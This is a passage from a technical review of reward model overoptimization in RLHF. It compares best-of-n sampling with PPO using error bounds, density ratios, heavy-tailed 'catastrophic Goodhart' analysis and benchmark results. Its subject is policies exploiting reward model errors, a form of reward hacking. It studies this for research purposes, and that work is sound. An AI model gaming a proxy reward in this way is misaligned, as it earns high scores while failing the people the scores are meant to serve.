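| Chat | Math (RewardMATH) | 59.4% | 59.3% | 56.5% |
| Chat | Code (RewardBench) | 75.4% | 83.0% | 78.6% |
| Math | New math comparisons | 97.1% | 97.2% | 97.9% |
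| Math | Chat | 48.7% | 47.5% | 54.0% |

Explicit models handled rewording better, while implicit ones matched or beat them on math and code after training on chat. Razin and colleagues attribute the implicit models' weakness on rewording to how training changes the scores. In an explicit model, raising one response's score also raises the scores of responses with similar internal representations, which mostly reflect meaning. An implicit model's score comes from the probabilities of particular words. Making the words of a preferred answer more likely can make a paraphrase less likely, because raising the probability of one word at a given position lowers the probability of the alternatives. In a small demonstration, they trained both kinds to favor agreement over disagreement and then changed the wording. The explicit models stayed at 100% accuracy, while the implicit ones fell to about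 2%, far below chance.

The explicit column, which covers newer models, also supports LeVine and colleagues' finding. Translating the responses into French lowered accuracy by about 11 points, and even paraphrasing them in English lowered it by 6.5. Some of that loss may be legitimate, because a rewrite can remove differences in style that had influenced the original preference. The change from math to chat is much more drastic. A reward model with 97% accuracy on familiar math comparisons did no better than guessing on chat, so accuracy on familiar data doesn't predict such a failure.

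Generative reward models don't avoid the problem in this comparison, since they did about as well as explicit ones on most of the tests. *RRC* (2026) reports that they rank responses much better than explicit models trained on the same data but bring only marginal gains when reinforcement learning uses their outputs as scores. One reason it gives is that when the model reasons before its verdict, the verdict's probability often collapses toward an extreme and is a poor measure of how much better a response is. *GRAM* (2025) reports more favorable results. In its PPO experiments, the gold score rose along with the proxy score when the proxy was a generative model that compared each response with a reference answer.

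Current reward models can also disagree widely in ways that accuracy on a fixed benchmark doesn't show. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared ten public reward models on rewritten prompts with answers from a pool of 20 language models. For every two reward models, they picked the ten pairs of answers on which the scores disagreed most and asked Claude Sonnet 4 which answer was better. Agreement with Claude ranged from 91.6% for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B to 24.9% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model that did much better than the Gemma model on RewardBench 2. The OpenAssistant model from the translation study reached 36.7%.

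These percentages cover only pairs that two reward models ranked differently. One of the models must be wrong about each such pair, and the ten agreement rates average almost exactly 50%. A rate of 24.9% therefore means that a model was usually wrong on these pairs, not that it misranks three quarters of all responses. But the test does examine large errors, which may be too rare in a random sample of pairs to affect the result.

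### Equal accuracy, different curves

Large errors matter because optimization favors the responses that the proxy scores highest. With n = 64, best-of-n has a 96% chance of picking a response that the proxy ranks in the top 5% of the base policy's responses. Two randomly chosen responses both fall in that top 5% only once in 400 pairs, so a test with 2,000 random pairs would contain about five comparisons between such responses.

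Take a prompt to which the base policy gives ten different responses with equal probability. Their gold scores are 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1. Two reward models rank them from highest to lowest proxy score as follows:

- Reward model A: 1, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2
- Reward model B: 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 1, 2, 3, 5, 4

A puts the worst response first and has everything else in order, which makes nine of the 45 possible pairs wrong. B has the five best responses in order and muddles the five worst, which also makes nine pairs wrong. Both have an accuracy of 80%. But their average gold scores under best-of-n are very different:

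| n | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 8.3 |
| 16 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| 64 | 1.0 | 10.0 |

With reward model A, the gold score rises slightly, peaks at n = 3 and then falls far below its starting value, while with reward model B it never falls. A's one bad error is on the worst response. This hardly matters at n = 2, because that response is rarely among the candidates, but at n = 64 it is almost always among them.

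Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in experiments with synthetic preferences in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. According to the paper's conference slides, reward models of similar accuracy can differ considerably in how they overoptimize. This need not contradict the tentative link that Gao and colleagues found between loss and robustness, because loss reflects the size of an error and accuracy does not. The slides also recommend spending a fixed test budget on more responses per prompt instead of more prompts.

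### Which tests predict overoptimization

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, asked which kind of accuracy test predicts the results of optimization. They used 14 public reward models and two policies, MetaMATH-Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on 500 math problems with checkable answers. They used the reward models as published, so the study did not control how much each one's training data differed from the policies' responses.

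For each reward model, Kim and colleagues traced best-of-n up to n = 1,024 and fitted Gao and colleagues' parabola to both the gold score f and the proxy score g. Their "degree of overoptimization" is the area between the two curves relative to the area under the gold curve:

γ = ∫|f − g| / ∫f.

γ uses the whole curve, but it measures the gap between the proxy and gold scores, not the fall in the gold score. A noisy reward model can therefore have a high γ even if the gold score never declines.

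For the MetaMATH policy, γ accounts for 99% of the variance in best-of-64 accuracy on the same problems. This is nearly automatic, since γ comes from best-of-n on those problems. On a separate set of 390 problems from Chinese college entrance exams, γ still accounts for 89% of the variance. Kim and colleagues also ran PPO with ten of the reward models, and γ accounts for 75% of the variance in those results. The PPO result covers only the end of training, when accuracy ranged from just 26.0% to 30.2%, compared with 26.2% to 56.2% for best-of-64. With 500 problems, each PPO accuracy has a standard error of about two points, so the ranking of the reward models under PPO is uncertain.

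Kim and colleagues then built accuracy tests in 16 ways and checked how well each predicted γ. The math part of RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, compares correct solutions written by people with wrong ones written by an early version of GPT-4. Accuracy on this test had an r² with γ of just 0.03 when the MetaMATH policy was used. The human solutions are much shorter, so a reward model can score well by favoring short answers. One OpenAssistant reward model scored 95.1% on this test, but only 20.2% after GPT-4o rewrote the correct solutions at greater length. It also performed worst of the 14 reward models under best-of-64. The same flaw casts doubt on the RewardBench math results of Razin and colleagues, where implicit models had their largest advantage. On RewardMATH, the two kinds of model performed about equally well.

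Better tests used wrong answers from many different models. With one wrong answer per problem, r² rose to 0.82. With nine, Kim and colleagues found an r² of 0.94 when the correct answer had to outscore all nine, and 0.85 when they averaged the nine separate comparisons. The stricter count, like best-of-n, depends on which answer scores highest.

The tests that best predicted γ differed from those that best predicted PPO results. One design had an r² of nearly 0.9 for γ but 0.74 for PPO, while another exceeded 0.83 for PPO. Kim and colleagues suggest that PPO depends more on a stable learning signal than on strict ranking, but they did not test this explanation separately.

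## Why the same reward error can cost best-of-n and reinforcement learning differently

Accuracy tests use a fixed set of responses, but optimization changes which responses matter, so the same reward model can do little harm under one method and a lot under another. Liu and colleagues list the amplification of reward error by optimization as one of the most important open problems in the statistics of RLHF. The amplification does have mathematical limits, though, and they differ between best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

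### From average error to selected error

A reward model's error on a response is the response's proxy score minus its gold score. Suppose that for some prompt the model overrates 1% of the base policy's responses by 5 points and scores the rest correctly, so the average error is 0.05 points. If the overrated responses have the highest proxy scores, best-of-64 returns one of them whenever at least one appears in the 64 draws, which happens 47% of the time. The average error of the returned responses is then 2.4 points, 47 times as large. If the overrated responses score below the median even with the extra 5 points, best-of-64 almost never returns them, and the average error is close to zero.

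The general rule uses the density ratio w = π(y|x) / π_base(y|x), which is how many times more likely response y is under the optimized policy than under the base policy:

average of Δ under π = average of w × Δ under the base policy.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows by the same reasoning that the change in gold score equals the covariance, under the base policy, between the gold score and w. Optimization therefore lowers the gold score exactly when the responses it makes more likely tend to have lower gold scores.

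### Three limits for best-of-n

Best-of-n gives a response at rank u the density ratio n·u^(n−1), which never exceeds n. A response can only win if it is among the candidates, and n draws give it at most n chances. This leads to a limit that requires only the average size of the error:

average |Δ| after selection ≤ n × average |Δ| under the base policy.

The limit is crude, because only the very top response has a ratio of n. A tighter one uses the root-mean-square (RMS) error, the square root of the average of Δ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of w × |Δ| is at most the RMS of w times the RMS of Δ. The average of w² is the integral of n²·u^(2n−2) from 0 to 1, which is n²/(2n−1), so

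average |Δ| after selection ≤ RMS error × √(n²/(2n−1)).

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives the equivalent result for the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of w² minus one. For large n, the factor is close to √(n/2).

The remaining limit assumes that errors under the base policy are sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, meaning roughly that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Then

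average Δ after selection − average Δ before ≤ σ√(2·KL).

Mroueh derives this inequality for rewards, but it also applies to errors and holds for any policy, including one trained with PPO. Aouad and colleagues used the same proof for the KL part of their ceiling.

For n = 64 and an RMS error of 0.2, the RMS factor is 5.68, so the limit is 1.14 points. If the errors are also sub-Gaussian with σ = 0.2, the limit falls to 0.50 points. At n = 1,000, the limit is 4.47 points without the sub-Gaussian assumption and 0.69 with it, so the assumption about tails matters more as n grows.

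These are worst cases. To reach the 1.14 points, the error would have to be about 0.003 at the 90th percentile of proxy scores and rise to 2.25 at the top. The worst case also differs for each n, so a graph of the limit against n does not show how any single reward model behaves.

Knowing the reward model's largest error on any response would give much better protection. Mroueh shows that if no response has an error above ε, the proxy gain under best-of-n exceeds the gold gain by at most 2ε, however large n is. An ordinary test set can't establish this limit because it may miss the largest errors.

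### Reinforcement learning has no cap of n

When a policy exactly maximizes the KL-penalized objective, its density ratio to the reference policy is proportional to exp(proxy score/β), so the ratio's upper bound depends on β and the range of the scores. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, the ratio can approach e^20 for a rare response that scores 1.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues find that the optimal policy for the proxy differs from the optimal policy for the gold score by a factor proportional to exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the proxy's error on a response and β is the weight on the KL penalty. At β = 0.2, overrating a response by 0.2 points multiplies its probability relative to a correctly scored response by 2.7. At β = 0.05, the same error multiplies it by 55.

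Suppose the base policy's proxy scores are normally distributed. For the KL-penalized optimum, the average of w² is then e^(2·KL), so the factor in the RMS limit is e^KL. At 3.17 nats, the divergence of best-of-64, that factor is 24, compared with 5.7 for best-of-64 itself. An RMS error of 0.2 could therefore become an average error of 4.8 points under the KL-penalized optimum, compared with 1.14 under best-of-64. At the divergence of best-of-1,000, the factors are about 370 for the KL-penalized optimum and 22 for best-of-1,000.

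The two methods can nevertheless look almost the same in ordinary measurements. In this example, at a KL divergence of 3.17 nats, the exact optimum raises the average proxy score by 2.5 standard deviations and best-of-64 by 2.3. Monteiro Paes and colleagues likewise found best-of-n close to the highest reward attainable at each KL divergence, in experiments on summarization and safety with n up to 10,000. PPO and GRPO, a related method without a value function, stayed well below that maximum. These comparisons use the reward that the methods were optimizing, so they measure efficiency, not overoptimization.

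(Monteiro Paes and colleagues also say that their exact formula for the attainable reward disproves the older √KL scaling. For normally distributed scores, however, the formula gives exactly σ√(2·KL), so the old scaling is correct in that case.)

PPO can also reach responses that the base policy would almost never write, because each update builds on the last. If ten rounds of training each make some type of response ten times more likely, a type that began at one in 10 billion can become common. Best-of-n would need about 10 billion draws on average to find one example. Small changes also multiply over a long response. If each of 100 tokens becomes twice as likely, the whole response becomes 2^100, or about 10^30, times more likely.

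A large density ratio doesn't always mean a large error, because PPO can change the policy in ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the true score. Under best-of-n, the density ratio w depends only on the proxy score's rank. Bounds based on the density ratio are therefore likely to overstate the harm from PPO more than the harm from best-of-n.

Mroueh also derives a rise and fall in the gold score for reinforcement learning, by assuming that the reward model's overestimation grows at least in proportion to the KL divergence. The gold gain is then at most σ√(2·KL) minus a constant times KL, which resembles the parabola that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n. However, the two KL terms are for different policies, one optimal for the proxy and the other for the gold score. The decline follows directly from the assumption about overestimation, so the result is more a consistent description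 than an independent explanation.

### Why a KL budget fails against heavy-tailed errors

A small KL budget keeps errors small under the sub-Gaussian limit, but that limit doesn't apply when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can then have an arbitrarily high average proxy score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

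Suppose the probability that a response from the base policy has an error larger than t is 1/t³, for t of at least 1. Errors above a million then occur once in 10^18 responses, and their average size is 1.5 million. If the optimized policy produces them once in 50,000 responses and otherwise behaves like the base policy, the average error rises by 30 points, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0006 nats. To get the divergence, we divide each response's probability under the optimized policy by its probability under the base policy, then average the logarithm of that ratio over the optimized policy's responses. The logarithm is about 31 for the extreme responses, but they add little to the average because they make up only 0.002% of the output. With normally distributed errors, the same KL divergence could raise the average error by no more than 3% of a standard deviation.

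The gold score barely changes in this example because nearly all the responses are still ordinary. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for this outcome, where the proxy score is extremely high but the policy is no better than before optimization.

Best-of-n is less exposed at any given n because its cap holds however heavy the tail is. Even if the proxy score were only the 1/t³ errors, best-of-64 would raise the average error from 1.5 to just about 5.4. A policy limited only by the same KL divergence, 3.17 nats, could raise it without limit. But a larger n doesn't solve the problem. Kwa and colleagues also study a policy that, much like best-of-n, keeps only responses whose proxy score is above a threshold. If the errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average gold score returns to the base policy's level as the threshold rises.

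Optimization can also fail when error is light-tailed, if the error depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that gold scores can grow without limit as the KL penalty weakens if quality has no upper bound, error and quality are both light-tailed, and the two are independent. In their counterexample without independence, quality follows a standard normal distribution. Only mediocre responses, those within one standard deviation of the mean, have any error, which is normal with mean zero and variance 4. The proxy is right on average at every level of quality, yet the responses that score above a very high threshold are almost all mediocre ones with large positive errors, so their average quality falls back to zero.

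To examine the tails of real reward scores, Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha, a public reward model, to score 16,000 texts by Llama-7B-chat. The scores were approximately normal. Scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. An adversarial search for high-scoring inputs found only text that Llama would almost never write. Producing the best of these inputs 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and raise the average score by about 0.02 points.

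This evidence covers very few reward models and concerns the tails of the scores rather than the errors, though light-tailed scores make heavy-tailed errors unlikely. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the overoptimization in Gao and colleagues' experiment probably came from a dependence between error and quality, but they don't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than public ones.

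### Adding the starting shift

All the limits so far use the error on the base policy's responses. Developers usually know the error on held-out data that resemble the reward model's training set. If those data came from another model, the relevant density ratio is a product:

π / π_train = (π_base / π_train) × (π / π_base),

where π_train is the distribution of the training responses. The first factor is the starting shift and the second is the effect of optimization. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) notes that density-ratio coefficients play the same role in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy has to learn from data that another policy collected.

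The starting ratio also depends on how common the prompt is. If a kind of prompt is twice as common in use as in training, and a response to it is twice as likely under the base policy as in the training data, the starting ratio for that prompt-response pair is 4.

Suppose the starting ratio is never above 4. The average error on the base policy's responses can then be up to 4 times the error on the training data, while the RMS error can be up to twice as large, because the factor of 4 applies to squared errors. If the errors are sub-Gaussian on the training data, the shift adds at most log 4, or 1.39 nats, to the KL divergence in the formula. The limits for n = 64 are then:

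| Known about errors on the training data | Without a starting shift | With a starting ratio of up to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average size 0.2 | 12.8 | 51.2 |
| RMS 0.2 | 1.14 | 2.27 |
| Sub-Gaussian, σ = 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

If proxy scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1, best-of-64 raises the proxy score by about 2.3 points. The RMS limit guarantees a gold score gain of at least 1.2 points without the shift, but almost no gain with it. These are worst cases, which occur only if the reward model's errors are concentrated on responses that were rare in its training data and that it now ranks at the top.

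If the base policy produces some responses that never occur in the training data, the starting ratio is infinite and none of these limits apply. A ratio of 4 for typical responses is also weak evidence of the ratio for rare ones. PPO can move to regions where the base policy and the training data differ much more, so the starting shift may affect it more than best-of-n even when both start from the same policy. A shift can also help if the training data came from a stronger model whose responses resemble those of the optimized policy, because the product of the ratios may then be smaller than with data from the base policy.

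*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates missing coverage with three possible responses, a, b and c, whose gold scores are 1, 0.5 and 0. The base policy produces them with probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%. The data contain only one comparison, in which a beats b. DPO's loss is then minimized whenever b has probability zero, however the policy divides the rest between a and c. An even split therefore minimizes the loss, but it lowers the average gold score from 0.675 to 0.5. The comparison is labeled correctly, and the drop in score comes entirely from c, which the data don't cover.

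### Coverage and the cost of a large n

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study how close best-of-n can come to an ideal policy when the reward model has RMS error ε on the base policy's responses. Their coverage coefficient C is the ideal policy's average density ratio relative to the base policy. It measures coverage by the base policy, not by the reward model's training data, and is large when the base policy rarely gives good responses. For example, if 5% of the base policy's answers to a math problem are correct and the ideal policy gives only those answers, in the same relative proportions, C is 20.

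With scores between 0 and R, the gold score under best-of-n falls short of the ideal policy's by at most a constant times

R·C·log(R/ε)/n + ε√n,

provided n is large enough compared with C. The first term shrinks with n, because more draws are more likely to include a good response. The second grows, because more draws are also more likely to include a badly overrated one. Huang and colleagues prove that the growth is real, by constructing cases in which the shortfall does increase with √n.

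Ignoring logarithmic factors, the best n is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), and the shortfall at that n is proportional to ε^(2/3). If a starting shift doubles ε, the best n falls by 37% and the shortfall rises by 59%. These figures are inferred from a theoretical limit, not measured, but they agree with the idea that a shift should make the peak come earlier.

No algorithm can guarantee a shortfall below about ¼·ε√C. For small errors, this is much less than the ε^(2/3) of best-of-n. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to a conflict in choosing n, which must be large to find good responses but small to avoid the reward model's errors.

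Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two jobs. It draws n responses from the base policy and gives each one the weight

max(0, (proxy score − λ) / β),

where λ is set so that the weights average 1. It then returns a response at random, with a probability proportional to its weight. The weight rises in a straight line with the proxy score instead of exponentially. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, no response becomes more than about 20 times as likely, compared with up to e^20 under the KL penalty. This weighting is the exact optimum when the penalty is the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster than KL for responses with a large w. With a suitable β, the shortfall is at most a constant times ε√C. The method distrusts all rare responses alike and does not estimate how uncertain the reward model is about each one.

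Once n is large enough, drawing more responses doesn't weaken this guarantee. Performance can still decline, but not below the guaranteed level.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods with public reward models on math and other problems with checkable answers. On GSM8K, which contains elementary-school math problems, they traced full accuracy curves for several base policies with an OpenAssistant reward model. Best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell, while the pessimistic sampler's did not fall. The results below are the end points for Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, given as changes in accuracy from the base policy with a budget of 8,192 responses per problem.

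| Reward model | Best-of-n | Pessimistic sampler |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The sampler helped mainly with the weakest reward model. The comparison also favors it, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for the sampler but not the best n for best-of-n. Many of the differences across their tasks were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because every correct answer counts equally. The ideal policy then has the same density ratio for every correct answer, and their theory predicts that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal in that case. The reward models came from elsewhere, so there was probably a starting shift, but the experiment did not vary it.

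*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) argues that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal when the goal is to win comparisons against another policy rather than maximize an average score. Best-of-n can still overoptimize when n is too large, so the paper proposes a variant that approximates a random choice among all responses above a proxy-score threshold. If 5% of the base policy's responses pass the threshold, no response becomes more than 20 times as likely as under the base policy.

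### Smoothing the choice

*Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) analyzes soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(s × proxy score). At s = 0 each response is equally likely to be picked, and as s grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. The paper first converts each score to its rank among the base policy's responses, so all scores lie between 0 and 1.

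A response is most favored when it scores 1 and all the others score 0, and even then its density ratio is at most n / (1 + (n−1)·e^(−s)). For n = 64 and s = 2, this cap is 6.7 instead of 64, and at the same s it never exceeds e², or 7.4, however many responses the developer draws. The factor in the RMS limit is at most the square root of the cap, so an RMS error of 0.2 becomes an average error of at most 0.52, compared with 1.14 for ordinary best-of-64. But the method often passes over the highest-scoring response even when that response is the best.

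Aminian and colleagues also derive a limit on the shortfall of ordinary best-of-n that, unlike Huang and colleagues' limit, stays finite as n grows. It uses the largest error on any response instead of the average squared error, and it depends on how often the base policy produces the top-scoring responses, which makes it hard to use for long text. If the base policy produces the top response by the proxy score and the top response by the gold score with a probability of one in a million each, the largest error must be below 0.0005 for the limit to fall below 1, the largest shortfall possible on this scale.

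Their main experiment is more directly useful. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model answered prompts meant to provoke harmful responses, with n from 1 to 256, and another language model judged harmlessness as the gold score. With ArmoRM as the proxy, harmlessness improved considerably under best-of-n. With Beaver, a weaker reward model, it declined at large n, and a smaller s reduced the decline. The results include full curves over n, but the Beaver scores all stayed close to 0.5, so both the damage and the benefit of smoothing were small. The two reward models also differ in more than their training data, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of a starting shift.

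### If a shift halves the initial gain

The limits suggest that PPO has more to lose from a starting shift than best-of-n. The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted lead to a less clear-cut prediction. Suppose a shift halves α, the initial gain per unit of distance, under both methods and leaves the fitted β unchanged. (This β is the one in the curves, not the strength of the KL penalty.)

Halving α cuts the peak gain of best-of-n to a quarter. It multiplies PPO's peak gain, β·e^(α/β − 1), by e^(−α/2β), so PPO's loss depends on the ratio α/β in its fit before the shift:

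| α/β for PPO | KL at PPO's original peak | Peak gain left under PPO | Peak gain left under best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 nats | 37% | 25% |
| 2.77 | 35 nats | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 55 nats | 22% | 25% |
| 4 | 403 nats | 14% | 25% |

PPO loses a larger share of its peak gain than best-of-n only if α/β is above about 2.8, which means its gold score originally peaked beyond about 35 nats of KL divergence. The threshold is the same if the shift doubles β instead of halving α, although best-of-n then keeps half its peak gain. PPO therefore loses a larger share in runs that could originally go further before overoptimizing.

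This is an inference from the fitted curves, because Gao and colleagues never trained a reward model on one policy's responses and used it on another's. It also assumes that the shift changes α by the same factor under both methods. That may not hold, since in their experiment reward model size changed α for best-of-n but not for PPO.

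## Reward models built from another model or trained on other prompts

The limits on reward error suggest that a starting shift hurts PPO more than best-of-n, but the fitted curves don't settle whether this is true. Malik and colleagues came closest to testing it directly in *RewardBench 2*, where they used 113 reward models for best-of-16 and 17 for PPO. Both methods started from the policy Tulu 3 8B SFT, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on example responses.

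### Best for best-of-16, worst for PPO

For best-of-16, the policy wrote 16 responses to each question from seven benchmarks, which cover math, code, factual knowledge, instruction following and chat. Each reward model picked one response per question, and the gold score is the average benchmark result of its picks. For PPO, the policy trained on prompts from the Tulu preference mix, which contains 270,000 comparisons. The gold score for PPO is the policy's average over nine benchmarks, and it was 54.1 before training.

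Twelve of the 17 reward models started from a Tulu model and were trained on the Tulu mix, so they matched the PPO run in both respects. Malik and colleagues made three of these deliberately bad by reversing preferences in their training data. Another three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own assistant version of the pretrained model that Tulu is built on. The last two started from Tulu but were trained only on the Skywork mix, 80,000 comparisons taken from existing datasets.

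| Reward models | Number | PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, Tulu data (some with Skywork data added) | 9 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Llama Instruct base, same kinds of data | 3 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |
| Tulu base, Skywork data only | 2 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Tulu base, reversed preferences | 3 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |

The three Llama-based reward models gave the best three results under best-of-16. Under PPO, they did worse than every other reward model with sound training data, and one of the deliberately bad models matched the best Llama-based one. The correlation between the best-of-16 and PPO results is about −0.5 when the deliberately bad models are excluded.

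Among the nine matched reward models, PPO results hardly depended on the reward model's quality. The weakest scored 48.0 under best-of-16 but 60.2 under PPO. All nine PPO scores were close to the 60.3 of a Tulu model trained on the same preference data with DPO.

A developer would not have seen this problem in accuracy tests. In *RewardBench 2*, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, and scores across the 113 reward models have a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results. But the Llama-based models also had the highest scores of the 17 on this test, and on the original RewardBench they scored 88.6 to 89.3, against at most 85.9 for the matched models. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers who plan to use PPO to apply the recipe of a leading reward model to their own model instead of downloading the finished one.

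### Separating the base model from the data

Malik and colleagues put the Llama-based and Skywork-only reward models in one group, but their results also let us look at each mismatch separately. The following reward models were all trained at the same learning rate for one pass through the data. Where a cell has two numbers, two reward models had the same listed settings.

| Base model | Training data | PPO | Best-of-16 |
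|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu SFT | Tulu + Skywork | 60.4 | 53.8 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu + Skywork | 54.5, 55.8 | 56.4, 55.7 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu | 59.5, 60.3 | 53.6, 53.0 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu | 56.4 | 54.7 |
| Tulu SFT | Skywork | 58.5 | 49.2 |

When the reward model was trained on both datasets together, changing only its base model from Tulu to Llama lowered the PPO result by 4.6 to 5.9 points, or 73% to 94% of the gain over the starting policy, but raised the best-of-16 result by about 2 points. With Tulu data alone, the same change lowered the PPO result by 3.1 to 3.9 points and again raised the best-of-16 result. Unfamiliar training prompts cannot explain these differences, since the data were the same. Chance is also unlikely to explain them, because reward models with identical settings differed by only 0.8 and 1.3 points under PPO.

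Changing only the data, from Tulu to Skywork, lowered the PPO result by 1.0 to 1.8 points and the best-of-16 result by 3.8 to 4.4, so this mismatch also hurt best-of-n. But the two datasets differ in more than their prompts. The Skywork mix is less than a third as large, and Tulu-based reward models trained on it were much worse at spotting factual errors. The Tulu mix also contains responses generated by the policy. Adding Skywork data to Tulu data did no harm under either method, so the Skywork mix probably lacked something useful rather than containing something misleading.

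The Llama mismatch was mild. Malik and colleagues used only reward models with the policy's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), because supporting a different one in PPO is complicated. Llama Instruct and Tulu therefore come from the same pretrained model and differ in their later training. The match also didn't have to be exact. Two of the nine matched reward models started from a later Tulu model that had been through DPO and reinforcement learning, and they reached 59.8 and 59.9 under PPO.

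### Reward models from other families

Reward models from a family unrelated to the policy's can still improve it slightly under reinforcement learning. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with several reward models, including four from the InternLM and Skywork series. All four raised the policy's scores on two chat benchmarks, from 6.76 to between 6.81 and 6.98 on AlignBench and from 8.47 to between 8.49 and 8.54 on MT-Bench. These are single scores for each trained policy, and there was no matched reward model of similar quality to compare against, so we can't tell how much the mismatch reduced the gains.

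*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applied six public reward models from the Skywork and InternLM2 series to a small Qwen policy, with both best-of-16 and PPO. A larger Qwen model provided the gold score by judging whether each answer met the needs of the particular user who had asked. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy on the benchmark and the quality of the resulting answers was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Accuracy therefore predicted answer quality no worse under PPO than under best-of-16, unlike in Malik and colleagues' experiments. However, with only six reward models, a rank correlation needs to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. Every reward model also came from a different family than the policy, so the study has no matched group and cannot confirm or refute the split between Tulu and Llama.

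### Peaks at an unknown depth

The two columns of results from Malik and colleagues average different benchmarks, so a PPO score of 56.4 and a best-of-16 score of 56.4 do not indicate equal performance. Only the ordering of reward models within each column is comparable.

The apparent difference between the methods may also come from how heavily each one optimized. Best-of-16 optimizes very lightly, with a KL divergence of 1.84 nats from the base policy. PPO may have moved much further, but its results don't include KL divergences.

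Each PPO score is also the best that any checkpoint reached over a range of training settings, so it doesn't show any decline that followed. Peak scores alone would not distinguish two cases reported by Raychev and colleagues. For judges that reason before answering, the trained judge's policy had the higher peak but later fell behind the off-the-shelf judge's. For judges that answer directly, the trained judge's policy stayed ahead throughout, with a peak of 961 Elo points against 476.

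The position of a peak also depends on the gold score. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), results on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval kept improving with longer PPO training, while those on IFEval (instruction following) and GSM8K (math) fell. An average over nine benchmarks can mix such rises and falls.

In the Llama result, the lowest of the three peaks was only 0.4 points above the starting policy. Each peak is the score of the best checkpoint, so it would still show a large gain if a Llama-based reward model had first improved the policy as much as a matched one and then made it worse. Either the gold score started falling very early or the reward model gave PPO little useful guidance from the start.

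### Why the base model might matter only under PPO

The explanation that best fits the limits on density ratios is that PPO moves the policy further from its starting point than best-of-16 does. Best-of-16 can make a response at most 16 times as likely, so a reward model that ranks ordinary Tulu responses well can still do badly under PPO. If this is right, the Llama-based reward models should lose their lead in best-of-n with a much larger n. Malik and colleagues instead repeated the PPO runs with a weaker KL penalty, lowering β from 0.05 to 0.0325, and the gap remained. A stronger penalty would have better tested whether the policy had moved too far.

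The spread of the scores could produce the same split without any error in the rankings. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so dividing them all by ten changes nothing. Under PPO, it makes the rewards weaker relative to the KL penalty. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied an idealized form of this training with very small steps and exact gradients. They proved that the time needed to raise the average gold score by a given amount is at least proportional to

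V^(−1/3),

where V is the variance of the reward model's scores over the initial policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. If V is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer, even for a reward model that ranks every pair correctly.

Razin, Wang and colleagues also showed that the same reward model can have a high variance for one policy and a low one for another. A Llama-based reward model might therefore rank Tulu's responses very well but score them too close together for PPO to make progress. The rerun with a weaker penalty is some evidence against the simplest version of this idea. Lowering β from 0.05 to 0.0325 in the training objective is equivalent to making all the rewards about 1.5 times larger relative to the penalty, and it didn't close the gap. The spread might have been too small by a much larger factor, though. A record of the proxy score during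 training would help to distinguish this explanation from overoptimization. The proxy score should also have risen slowly if the spread was too small, whereas under overoptimization it would have kept climbing.

A reward model can also hold PPO back by being right about mediocre responses. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyzed which responses gain probability during training. In the simplest case they consider, a response's logit (the number that determines its probability) grows at a rate of

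probability of the response × (its score − the average score).

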